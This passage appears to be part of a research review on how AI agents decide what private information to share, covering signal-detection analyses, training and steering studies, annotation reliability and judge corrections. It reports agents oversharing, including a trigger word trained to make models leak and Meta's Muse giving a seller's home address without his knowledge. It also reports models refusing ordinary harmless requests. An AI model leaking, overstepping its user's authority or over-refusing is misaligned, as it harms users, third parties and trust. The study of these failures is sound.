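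Fu and colleagues found a much worse tradeoff with a privacy instruction, which reduced GPT-5's leaks by two points but its conveyance by twelve. The two studies used different models, wording and scoring. Tamber and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which an agent had already leaked, so their prompt had more leaks to prevent.

These rates count whole messages, so they don't convert directly into d′. With the plain prompt, a larger model, Qwen3-8B, leaked in 74.6% of messages and omitted something in 41.2%. Treating these as F and 1 − H gives a d′ of −0.44, which would mean the model shared protected facts more readily than needed ones. If each scenario had three protected and three needed facts, and the model decided on each independently, the same percentages would give a d′ of about 1.3.

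### Steering and training models to act

The tool-use study *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests directly whether the criterion can move alone. Its questions, called FLIPACT, describe a physical situation and a tool, and ask whether using the tool is wise. The researchers give each situation a number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool a number m for how far it moves things and in which direction. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

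Evidence = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" when the result is above zero. Many of the questions come in groups of four, which cross two tools with two situations:

| | Humidifier (m = 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (m = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (v = −2) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| Dangerously wet room (v = 3) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need. A model that approves of humidifiers in general gets one humidifier question right and the other wrong, so it must consider the situation to score well. A disclosure test can use the same crossed design by pairing each of two facts with each of two recipients, but the formula does not carry over.

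The researchers fitted a curve to each model's rate of "yes" answers as the evidence increases. The curve's slope, a, measures sensitivity, and the evidence level at which the curve crosses 50%, τ, measures the criterion. They tested 44 open models. Of the 21 whose criterion they could estimate well with reasoning turned off, 18 answered "yes" less often than the formula warranted. Size does not explain the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

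The researchers moved the criterion by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. They computed the vector from the difference between the activations that precede the model's own "yes" and "no" answers. They then distilled the shift into the weights of an unsteered copy by training it to reproduce the steered model's answers. For comparison, they also trained copies on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions not used in training.

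| Model | Sensitivity a: before | Steered answers | Correct answers | Criterion τ: before | Steered answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Training on steered answers made all four models more ready to act, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity. Their accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because they had started out too reluctant to act. Training on correct answers raised every model's sensitivity and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

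Training with the correct answers also brought τ close to zero. Part of that change came from higher sensitivity, because τ roughly tracks the criterion c divided by sensitivity. For Qwen3-8B, the rise in slope from 0.47 to 1.09 would by itself have reduced τ from 2.33 to about 1.0. Because τ fell to almost exactly zero, the training must have moved c as well.

These results show that a developer can move the criterion without changing sensitivity, but not that steering usually does so. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by requiring sensitivity to stay close to its original value, which excluded settings that would have damaged it. Sensitivity may also have changed even where the change was not statistically significant. The slope for Mistral-Small-24B fell by more than a quarter, and a further statistical test could rule out a meaningful change for only two of the four models.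 A separate trial tested steering alone on When2Call, which measures whether models know when to call a software tool. Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly towards acting, but only four passed both of the researchers' checks that the effect was specific to the chosen vector.

A shift towards "yes" may also reflect a preference for the word itself. The researchers reversed some questions so that "no" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Most of the distilled shift then changed direction, so on FLIPACT the models had mainly learned to say "yes". An agent writing to a clinic isn't answering a yes-or-no question. Two other benchmarks in the study also lack a yes-or-no answer, and on those the two models that the researchers checked moved further towards acting than copies trained only to favor "yes". For Qwen3-8B, though, the word preference alone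 produced half to three quarters of the shift.

A model's criterion on FLIPACT hardly predicted its criterion elsewhere. Across 18 models, the correlation was close to zero on three of four other tests of when to act. On the fourth it was 0.51, but that result depended on three models. Changes in the criterion carried over much better. After distillation, the criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that the researchers scored. The gains in sensitivity from training on correct answers did not carry over in this way. On the outside benchmarks, sensitivity rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers had similar effects.

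If disclosure behaves the same way, training an agent on clinic bookings could make it more open or more guarded with everyone while improving its judgment only about clinics. The developer would need to check how often it overshares and undershares with employers and strangers too. A shift in the same direction can also raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another. Distillation raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but lowered it by about ten where Mistral-Small-24B was already acting on nearly every warranted case.

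The researchers mostly avoided this problem by using 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the steering. Only one of 25 combinations of model and benchmark then got worse. On the benchmarks with a fixed answer word, making that word more or less likely worked as well as steering.

### Blank images and temperature

Some changes move a model's criterion unintentionally. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The picture clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, towards refusing in ten and towards answering in seven. In this table, a positive shift means more refusals.

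| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with image | Harmful requests refused, without → with image | Shift in threshold | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean version) | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | −0.29 | −0.75 |

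With the image, Gemma refused more and LLaVA refused less, but their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discrimination, measured by d′) barely changed. Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests with the image but no fewer harmless ones, so most of its change was a loss of discrimination. A study with only harmful requests would have found similar drops in refusals for LLaVA and Pixtral. Across the 22 settings, d′ showed no clear change in 11, fell in eight and rose in three.

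Photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank picture, while filler text of the same length mostly did not. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not change how the model processed the request's words, but the threshold still moved. Zhang and colleagues also measured the average internal change the image caused in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they added that change to requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65 in 100. With a random change of the same size, the model refused 39 in 100. The image therefore seems to act late, on the decision to refuse, at least in that model.

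Agents that handle forms and letters routinely process images. If images shift disclosure thresholds as they shift refusal thresholds, a text-only test would give the wrong operating point for an agent that reads a clinic's scanned form. The direction of the error would depend on the model, so the developer would have to measure it.

Temperature has drawbacks as a control because it changes several things at once. In Cacioli's study of factual questions, a higher temperature both increased the area under the ROC curve and moved the criterion. For the base version of Llama 3, c rose from −2.51 to −1.43 as the temperature went from 0.1 to 2.0, and the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. Sensitivity can rise while answers get worse because here it measures how well the probability of an answer separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent's messages could likewise become less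 reliable at a temperature that improves some internal measure of its judgment.

In exploratory tests, Cacioli also compared prompts that encouraged liberal or conservative answering, but they did not produce a graded shift in criterion. The conservative prompt made two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions and lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. This resembles the apparent loss of discrimination in GPT-5 after Fu and colleagues told it to protect privacy. By contrast, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 differed by only 0.06 in sensitivity but by 0.48 in criterion, which is consistent with instruction tuning mainly changing how readily the model responds. Cacioli's results are only suggestive because they come from three small models.

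Asking a model how it will behave is not a safe substitute for these measurements. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Their predictions were good overall, with d′ between 2.4 and 3.5. But Llama 3.1 405B predicted refusal far too often, with a criterion of −0.86, and was right only 80% of the time despite a d′ of 3.29. Predictions were least accurate for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, which are also the requests most affected by a change in threshold. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

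### Training agents to disclose appropriately

Any reward used to train an agent sets how much a leak counts relative to an omission, even if the developer never chose that ratio. In CI-RL, an earlier training method, the reward is the share of needed facts in the response minus the share of protected facts. For a single message this is H − F, which is highest at a neutral criterion. An agent trained on it would share too much in a job where leaks do the most harm, and too little in one where nearly every fact is needed.

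Tamber and colleagues compared two other rewards on a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. One came from a reward model trained on people's preferences and their labels for leaks, but not their labels for omissions, which were too rare to learn from. The other came from a judge that read the annotators' full notes on each scenario, including what a response had left out. Both rewards penalized very short messages, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

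| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, plain prompt | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward model without omission labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with annotators' notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The two trained versions leaked almost equally often, so they would look equivalent on a test that measured only leaks. Since the scenarios and scoring were also the same, the eleven-point gap in omissions suggests that the second version discriminates better. With 200 scenarios, the gap is a little over twice its standard error if we treat the two sets of messages as independent. Comparing agents at the same leak rate avoids the difficulty of converting whole-message rates into d′. However, agents will match in leak rate only by chance unless the tester varies each agent's criterion.

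*It Takes Two* (2026) presents SELFCI, a method that separates the pressure to share from the pressure to withhold. The model first writes reasons why each needed fact is appropriate to share and why each protected fact is not. The same model then serves as two teachers, one prompted with the reasons for sharing and the other with the reasons for withholding. Training pulls the model towards both teachers, with a weight of λ on the sharing teacher and 1 − λ on the withholding teacher. The trained model omits more needed facts at λ = 0 and leaks more protected facts at λ = 1. The weight works like a criterion set during training, and the main results use λ = 0.5.

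The main test has 73 tasks. A response passes on integrity if it contains no protected facts, and on utility if it contains every needed fact.

| Model | Integrity, before → after | Utility, before → after | Both, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 82% | 53% → 81% | 35% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39% → 72% | 56% → 68% | 18% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% → 84% | 68% → 62% | 23% → 53% |
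| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 44% → 78% | 68% → 59% | 27% → 44% |

Llama and DeepSeek improved on both measures, which a change of criterion alone can't explain. Qwen and Olmo gained integrity but lost some utility, so we need a rough calculation to tell whether their d′ rose. If each task had one needed and one protected fact, Qwen's d′ would have risen from 0.10 to 1.29. If each task had three of each, and the model decided on each fact independently, d′ would have risen from 1.72 to 2.62. The level depends heavily on the number of facts, but the gain is about 1 either way. For Olmo, which lost the most utility of the seven models in the study, the gain is between 0.5 and 0.7. Under this calculation, both models also became more reluctant to share.

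The models may have learned something narrower than these gains suggest. The training and test tasks come from the same synthetic collection, so a model could have learned that collection's labeling patterns. The scoring also looks for exact keywords, so a protected fact shared in other words counts as withheld. On PrivacyLens, which was not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage fell from 47% to 36%, while its average helpfulness barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.42 out of 3. That is encouraging, though a helpfulness rating doesn't measure the same thing as a conveyance rate.

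The reasons for sharing or withholding facts seem to matter. When the researchers gave Qwen3-4B's teachers only a list of which facts to share and which to withhold, the trained model's utility was 55%, compared with 69% when the teachers also had reasons, and its integrity was 80% instead of 82%. A change in how readily the model shares facts would have raised one measure and lowered the other, so the reasons probably helped it tell which facts to share.

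### Harmless training data that increases leaks

Training can also make disclosure worse even when the data contains no privacy violations. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,000 examples of office assistance. In one version of the data, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant. In the other, it did the same tasks but asked for permission first. Training on the first version reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70% of its starting value, and training on the second reduced it by less than 1.5%.

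Goel and colleagues report that accuracy fell from about 90% to between 6% and 12%. They also report a 98% relative drop for the worst case, GPT-4o-mini, which would leave less than 2%. The two sets of figures do not quite fit, but both show a severe drop. Training on ordinary public data had milder effects. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% of its starting value after training on empathetic conversations, by 17% to 19% after customer-support exchanges, and by 19% to 20% after code that prints its internal variables. Training on school mathematics made almost no difference.

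Goel and colleagues conclude that the models lost their ability to reason about privacy norms. Their accuracy scores cannot establish this, because withholding is the right answer to every PrivacyLens case. A model that could still reason about the norms but shared much more readily would get the same score. The criterion must have moved in the worst cases, because an agent that leaks 88% of protected items and is no worse than chance at telling items apart has a criterion of about −1.2 or lower. Determining whether d′ also fell would require a conveyance rate.

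The researchers also compared Llama-3-8B's activations for privacy-preserving and leaking responses. After training, the direction separating the two had partly reversed in the final layer, while the equivalent direction for common-sense questions had barely changed. This is evidence of a change specific to privacy, but every privacy-preserving response in the comparison is also a refusal to share, so the direction could represent readiness to share rather than knowledge of the norms.

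Another of their experiments is better explained by a change in how readily models share information. They trained models to use information freely when a trigger word appeared and to ask permission otherwise. The models leaked private information when they saw the trigger but otherwise protected privacy as before, so training on the permissive examples had evidently not erased what they knew about privacy. The effect of the permissive data could also be partial. GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy shrank from 98% to 65% when half of the examples came from the version that asked permission.

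The milder cases would best separate the two explanations. Suppose GPT-4o-mini started at 90% accuracy and conveyed 90% of needed items, for a d′ of 2.56. After training on empathetic conversations, its accuracy would be about 68% and its leak rate 32%. If only its criterion had moved, it would convey 98% of needed items. If it still conveyed 90%, its d′ would have fallen to 1.75. CIMemories, the other benchmark in the study, labels some facts as necessary and others as inappropriate, so it could be used to measure the share of needed items conveyed, but Goel and colleagues used it only to count inappropriate disclosures.

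## Human judgments as the answer key and as the source of costs

To calculate leak rates and conveyance rates, someone must decide which items should have stayed private and which the recipient needed. People must also supply the cost ratio, because an agent's behavior doesn't show how many omissions are as bad as one leak.

### Agreement on leaks and omissions

To build PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues recruited 599 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each annotator read a scenario, the user's instruction and two messages written by models. They marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something relevant, then chose the better message. The study kept 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs. The last column below is a new calculation from the published figures.

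| Label | Share of messages marked | Agreement between two annotators | κ | Second annotator agrees when the first marks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 58% | 78.4% | 0.558 | 81% |
| Omission | 16.5% | 75.8% | 0.120 | 27% |

The statistic κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each marked a random 58% of messages as leaking would agree on 51% of them. Two who each marked a random 16.5% as omitting something would agree on 72%, mostly because both would say "no omission". The observed agreement on omissions, 75.8%, is barely higher.

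So κ falls when a label is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. Suppose two annotators each correctly label 90% of the messages that contain an omission and 90% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of messages however common omissions are, but κ is 0.64 when half the messages contain an omission and 0.25 when 5% do.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low κ for omissions largely to this effect. Their explanation is reasonable, but the omission labels are still unreliable. When one annotator marks an omission, a second marks the same message only about a quarter of the time, so one person's label is weak evidence that a message left out something important.

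The task's design probably contributed, because annotators saw the two messages but not the emails and files the agent had read. If both messages to a clinic left out the penicillin allergy, an annotator could not know it existed. These labels will tend to miss facts that both messages omit, so a conveyance rate based on the labels would be too high. Asking people to judge a list of facts before they see any message would avoid the problem.

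What people have just read also affects what they notice. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) studied people overseeing an agent's drafts. In one group, 21.2% mentioned privacy before seeing a draft with a leak, and 57.6% did afterwards. Every pair in PrivacyAlign includes a message that all three judge models classified as leaking, so its annotators may have been more alert to privacy than a user who glances at one draft.

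### What a faulty key does to the scores

Even a perfect agent will appear to make mistakes if the answer key is wrong. The table shows the best score it could get if the given share of each kind of label, "needed" and "protected", were wrong.

| Share of labels wrong | Measured H | Measured F | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 4.65 |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 3.29 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
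| 20% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

The three office workers who checked the CI-Work key would have d′ values of 3.3, 2.7 and 1.9 against it if their disagreements fell equally on needed and protected items. Kimi-K2's d′ of 2.8 is within this range, so CI-Work may have limited ability to show that another model is better.

Random errors can also make a perfect agent look too reticent. Suppose a test has 100 needed items and 900 protected ones, and the annotators mislabel a tenth of each. The answer key lists 180 items as needed, but only 90 of them are. An agent that shares exactly the right 100 items gets a conveyance rate of 50% and a leak rate of 1.2%, which gives a criterion of 1.13. A developer who trusted those figures would loosen the agent's threshold for sharing, even though it was already right.

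When a language model writes the answer key, the errors in the key may follow a pattern. Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 regenerate the labels for CIMemories, whose original labels are not public. GPT-5.5 marked a past violation over medication records as something a job applicant needed to tell a potential employer. In PrivacyLens, they found a case where a user asks the agent to send a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The key labels the user's available dates and questions for the doctor as sensitive, so an agent that follows the instruction is marked down for leaking.

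### Correcting an automated judge

Most benchmarks also use a language model to decide whether a message disclosed an item. Suppose this judge detects a share s of real disclosures and wrongly reports a share f of non-disclosures. An agent's measured leak rate is then

Measured F = s × F + f × (1 − F)

and solving for the true rate gives

F = (measured F − f) / (s − f)

The same correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, applies to H. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of the messages gives estimates of s and f.

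If an agent conveys 90% of needed items and leaks 10% of protected ones, a judge with an s of 80% and an f of 5% will measure those rates as 72.5% and 12.5%. The agent's d′ then appears to be 1.75 instead of 2.56, and its criterion 0.28 instead of 0. The judge's errors make a neutral agent look less discerning and more reticent. The judge overstates this agent's leak rate, but it would understate any leak rate above 20%.

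The correction adds uncertainty. With 500 protected items and a human-labeled sample of 100 disclosures and 100 non-disclosures, the corrected leak rate in this example is 10%, plus or minus about 6.5 percentage points. Ignoring the judge's errors would suggest a margin of only 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to decide how many labels of each kind to collect. Here, labeling about 170 non-disclosures and 30 disclosures would reduce the margin to 5.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from f.

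A poor judge or a tiny sample can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. In one set where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, the judge reported none, and the correction formula turns a measured rate of zero into zero or a negative number. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one data set had only three human labels of one kind, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

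A judge may also be more accurate for some agents than for others. Suppose two agents each leak 20% of protected items, one in plain words and the other through hints. A judge that never raises a false alarm but detects 90% of the plain leaks and 50% of the hints will report rates of 18% and 10%. Correcting both with the average detection rate of 70% gives 26% and 14%, which widens the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in judgments of exam answers, where applying a shared correction ranked the better of two models below the worse one with high confidence. Testers should therefore check the judge separately for each agent. They should also check it separately for needed and protected items, since a drug allergy is usually easier to spot in an email than a hint about a job search.

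The correction can only make the judge's results match the sample of human labels, and those labels may be poor. Tamber and colleagues labeled 60 messages themselves with particular care. Their annotators' majority labels agreed with these at a κ of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. Four judge models averaged 0.45 and 0.29 without annotators' notes, and 0.54 and 0.37 when they saw notes on the other message in the pair. In a separate test on new messages, the notes raised the judges' average agreement with one another on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. Some of that larger gain may come from mistakes in the notes that several judges repeated.

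### What people accept from an agent

An answer key usually assumes one right answer for everyone. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much people agree on that answer in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They showed 169 people in the United States about ten scenarios each, from a set of 60 based on PrivacyLens. For each scenario, participants said whether they would be comfortable with each of nine messages, which ranged from vague to very detailed and from anonymous to fully named. One message about a survivor of domestic violence says that "a friend of mine" is settling into a healthier routine. Another gives her name, mentions her morning jogs in the park and names the center where she went to a meeting.

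*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that participants accepted half of the messages, although PrivacyLens treats all these scenarios as privacy violations. They accepted 74% of the vaguest anonymous messages and 29% of the most detailed named ones. Two people judging the same scenario in the same role agreed on 59% of messages on average, compared with the 50% expected if each accepted a random half. The same person's pattern of answers matched from one scenario to another only 64% of the time.

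The researchers told some participants that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically. This made them more sensitive to names and other identifying details, but not stricter about everything. When participants imagined receiving a message about someone else, delegation to an AI reduced acceptance of fully named versions by 13 to 15 percentage points and raised acceptance of the more detailed anonymous versions by 14 to 16. These sizes are uncertain because each combination of role and sender had only about 28 participants, and a few strict people could affect the results for many scenarios. Still, an answer key based on what people accept from human senders may be too lenient about names when an agent sends the message.

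People's comfort with sharing also depends on the recipient. Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Taste for Privacy*, asked 782 students at the University of Vermont how comfortable they were sharing identifiable data with 17 kinds of recipient, on a seven-point scale. On average, the students were most comfortable with friends, medical professionals and relatives, and least comfortable with strangers and unfamiliar companies. Comfort also differed between groups of students. People of color were 0.65 points less comfortable than white students with the police. Gay and lesbian students were 0.71 points less comfortable than heterosexual students with medical professionals, while students in therapy were 0.48 points more comfortable with them than other students were. An agent that applied the average attitude towards medical professionals would share too much for some of these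 students and too little for others.

The participants had volunteered to share their data with researchers, so they may be less concerned about privacy than other students. The survey also didn't specify which data the recipient would get or why, so it omits much of the context required to apply contextual integrity. Its results can suggest how cautious a default should be for each kind of recipient, but not whether a clinic should receive a particular fact.

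### Learning one user's boundaries

If people differ this much, an agent might do better by learning from its own user's past decisions. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, using two earlier surveys, one about smart home assistants and one about student records. Neither survey was about agents acting for users. The researchers gave models 60 answers from each of 500 people in the first survey and 302 in the second, then had the models predict ten more answers per person.

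They report F1 scores, which combine the fraction of the model's "share" decisions that were right with the fraction of appropriate requests it approved. The published scores for both classes and the number of requests of each kind are enough to calculate H and F. The table does this for GPT-5 on the smart home survey.

| What GPT-5 had to go on | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sense of privacy norms | 18% | 7% | 0.56 | 1.21 |
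| Norms drawn from the whole survey | 68% | 35% | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| The user's 60 past answers | 69% | 3% | 2.34 | 0.67 |

The general norms mostly made GPT-5 more willing to share. The user's own answers greatly improved its ability to tell which requests that user would accept. Some of the improvement may reflect only how permissive each person was overall, because pooling users with different base rates can raise d′. The researchers also removed neutral answers, which probably made the task easier.

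CIDER helps separate these effects. GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of a person's decisions correctly with no history and 65.9% with only the yes-or-no answers from six earlier scenarios. Adding the content of those scenarios and messages raised this to 72.5%. So more than a third of the gain came from answers that revealed little except how permissive the person was. For most models, the history reduced one kind of error but increased the other for at least some types of message. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both kinds for all nine types.

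Flemings and colleagues also built a system called ARIEL, which acts only when an earlier decision implies the answer and otherwise asks the user. For example, a user who gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably share part of it for the same purpose. On the student records survey with GPT-5, ARIEL's F1 score for appropriate requests was 84.8%, against 74.0% for GPT-5 using the past answers directly. However, ARIEL answered only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, and GPT-5 alone scored 82.0% on those. Most of the advantage therefore came from selecting which requests to leave to the user. This version would ask the user about 47% of requests, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden each question is.

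Inconsistent answers from users also limit how accurately an agent can predict their judgments. Of 20 ARIEL errors that the researchers examined, five involved contradictory answers. One person refused to let an assistant share bank details to make transactions but allowed it to share them for no stated purpose. An agent that reasoned perfectly from the first answer would get the second wrong.

### Where a cost ratio could come from

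None of these surveys gives a cost ratio. Someone who rates a disclosure "uncomfortable" has not said how many missed facts they would accept to prevent it. A developer could ask users for the ratio directly, but many people would struggle to answer in the abstract. Lovato and colleagues also review research on the "privacy paradox", in which people who express strong concerns about privacy give up their data anyway.

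Choosing between errors is easier. Suppose a user compares two agents, each handling 100 needed and 100 protected items. One leaks 1 item and omits 20, and the other leaks 5 and omits 5. The first agent leaks four fewer items but omits 15 more, so a user who prefers it must think a leak is at least 3.75 times as bad as an omission. A few more comparisons would narrow the range. The developer could then put the ratio into the threshold formula.

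PrivacyAlign's data could support a similar estimate, because annotators chose between messages as well as marking their faults. An analyst could fit a model in which each fault lowers the chance that people prefer a message, then divide the weight for leaks by the weight for omissions. However, the omission labels are unreliable, and random errors in them would tend to shrink the omission weight, making leaks look worse relative to omissions than people think they are. Annotators also bear none of the consequences, so their choices may differ from those of a patient or a job seeker.

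Another approach is to estimate the harm. Suppose leaving out a penicillin allergy leads to a reaction once in 200 cases, at a cost of $10,000. Suppose also that a receptionist who hears about a job interview tells the employer once in 10,000 cases, at a cost of $50,000. The expected harms are $50 and $5, which gives a cost ratio of 0.1 and a threshold of 9%. This method makes the assumptions explicit, but the result depends on rare events that are hard to estimate, and money is a poor measure of humiliation or lost trust.

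Legal and professional duties more often set limits on leaks and omissions than ratios for weighing one against the other. The Caldicott principles, for example, require that omissions count, but they don't specify how many omissions equal a leak. A legal ban on a disclosure is better represented as a cap on the leak rate, and a legal duty to report a fact as a minimum conveyance rate.

### Disagreeing about norms and disagreeing about costs

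Two people who want different behavior from an agent may disagree about what is appropriate or about which error is worse. Suppose one thinks a manager is entitled to know why an employee is away, and the other thinks the reason is private. They need different answer keys, and the same agent will have a different H, F and d′ under each. If they instead agree that the reason is private but disagree about how harmful it is to reveal it, they can use the same key. The agent's H and F stay the same, and only the best threshold changes.

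A participant who answers "no" to a yes-or-no question about comfort may think the message is clearly wrong, or may think it is probably fine but not worth the risk. The pattern of answers across participants can help distinguish these reasons. If people differed only in how strict they were, everyone who accepted four of the nine messages would accept the same four. People who accepted a different four would be disagreeing about which features matter.

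The survey of agent users shows some sign of the latter. For messages about other people, Guo and colleagues estimated that participants with a high need for privacy would accept 15% of fully named versions, compared with 25% for those with a low need. For anonymous versions, the figures were 72% and 71%. If the high-need participants were more cautious in general, they should have accepted fewer anonymous versions too. They seem to object to names in particular, so a stricter threshold for everything would make the agent withhold anonymous details that they are happy to share.

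### Information about other people

The person who sets an agent's threshold may not be the one harmed by a leak. In one PrivacyAlign scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to send a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations. The officer needs names, family sizes and registration numbers, but Claude Opus 4.7 added the children's malnutrition measurements and a mother's symptoms. Sharing those details mostly harms the families, while the aid worker would face much of the inconvenience if the agent left out something the officer needed.

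Suppose an omission costs the user 1, and a leak costs the user nothing but costs a third party 5. If only the user's costs count, the ratio of leak cost to omission cost is 0 and the agent should share everything. If both people's costs count, the ratio is 5 and the threshold for sharing is 83%. An agent that learns its threshold from the user's approvals will learn a threshold of 0 if the user is indifferent to the third party. Guo and colleagues argue that users should not have sole authority over other people's information, especially when the stakes are high. Adding up everyone's costs is one way to respect that, but a large enough benefit to the user can still outweigh serious harm to someone who never agreed to it. A cap on leaks about third parties would protect them more firmly.

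Users in the survey were not noticeably careless about others. When the information concerned someone else, participants who imagined sending it accepted about as much disclosure as those who imagined being its subject. However, the cases were hypothetical, and an average can look the same even if a minority is careless. The result also provides no evidence about users who gain from exposing someone, as in a dispute with a former partner.

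An agent that doesn't notice that information involves other people will give their interests no weight, whatever cost ratio its developer has chosen. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 97 scenarios in which shared data, such as a group photo or a contact list, revealed facts about several people. Six models scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to more than one person, but the right answer was always "yes", so a model could score 100% without reading the scenario. Seven of the eight scored below 74% when they had to identify the other people affected. Newer models may do better.

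## Disclosures observed in deployed agents

The evidence so far comes from tests, experiments and surveys, in which a researcher decides what the agent knows and who is asking. Records of agents in ordinary use show what people let their agents see and whom the agents told. But these records usually list only what the agents disclosed, so they can't be used to calculate a conveyance rate and can seldom be used to calculate a leak rate.

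### Agents posting about their owners

Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents write the posts and their owners are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, which can give them access to their owners' files and conversations, so an agent may already have a lot of information about its owner when it joins. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected posts from the platform's first week. About 1.6 million agents had registered, but only 20,894 had posted. The researchers studied 44,588 posts by the 10,659 agents whose posts had some text and whose owners had a linked Twitter account with usable tweets.

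A language model, Claude Haiku, read each post separately and marked whether it revealed anything about the owner's health, finances, location, occupation, habits or relationships. The researchers removed any category that already appeared in the agent's public profile, and counted only the posts that the model had flagged with high confidence. By this count, 6,220 posts (14.0%) disclosed something, and 3,685 agents (34.6%) did so at least once. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. About three quarters of the disclosing posts revealed something about the owner's work, 12% about money and 2.4% about health.

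Neither percentage is a leak rate, which would divide disclosures by the number of protected facts that the agents had and could have posted. An agent that knew nothing about its owner had nothing to withhold, but its posts still count toward the total. The share of agents that disclosed something also depends on how much they wrote, and was 47.9% among those with at least five posts.

Some of the disclosures may have been appropriate. A job title would count as a disclosure even if the owner displayed it on Twitter or had told the agent to mention it. Luo and colleagues doubt that most owners planned these posts, partly because 47% of the posts were negative or mocking. That is modest evidence, since an owner could have asked to be teased. The researchers also identified 942 agents whose posting patterns suggested that a person might be controlling them.

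The researchers couldn't calculate a conveyance rate either, because they had no list of facts that readers needed. An agent that never mentioned its owner on Moltbook might be discreet, or it might share so little that it would also fail to tell a clinic about the owner's allergy.

Agents that more closely resembled their owners in topics, values, mood and style were slightly more likely to disclose something, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance. They may have been more inclined to share or, as in the comparison of memory systems, may just have had more information to leak.

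### A seller's address

Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, adds that the buyer had brought his wife and daughter and gave up after 20 minutes.

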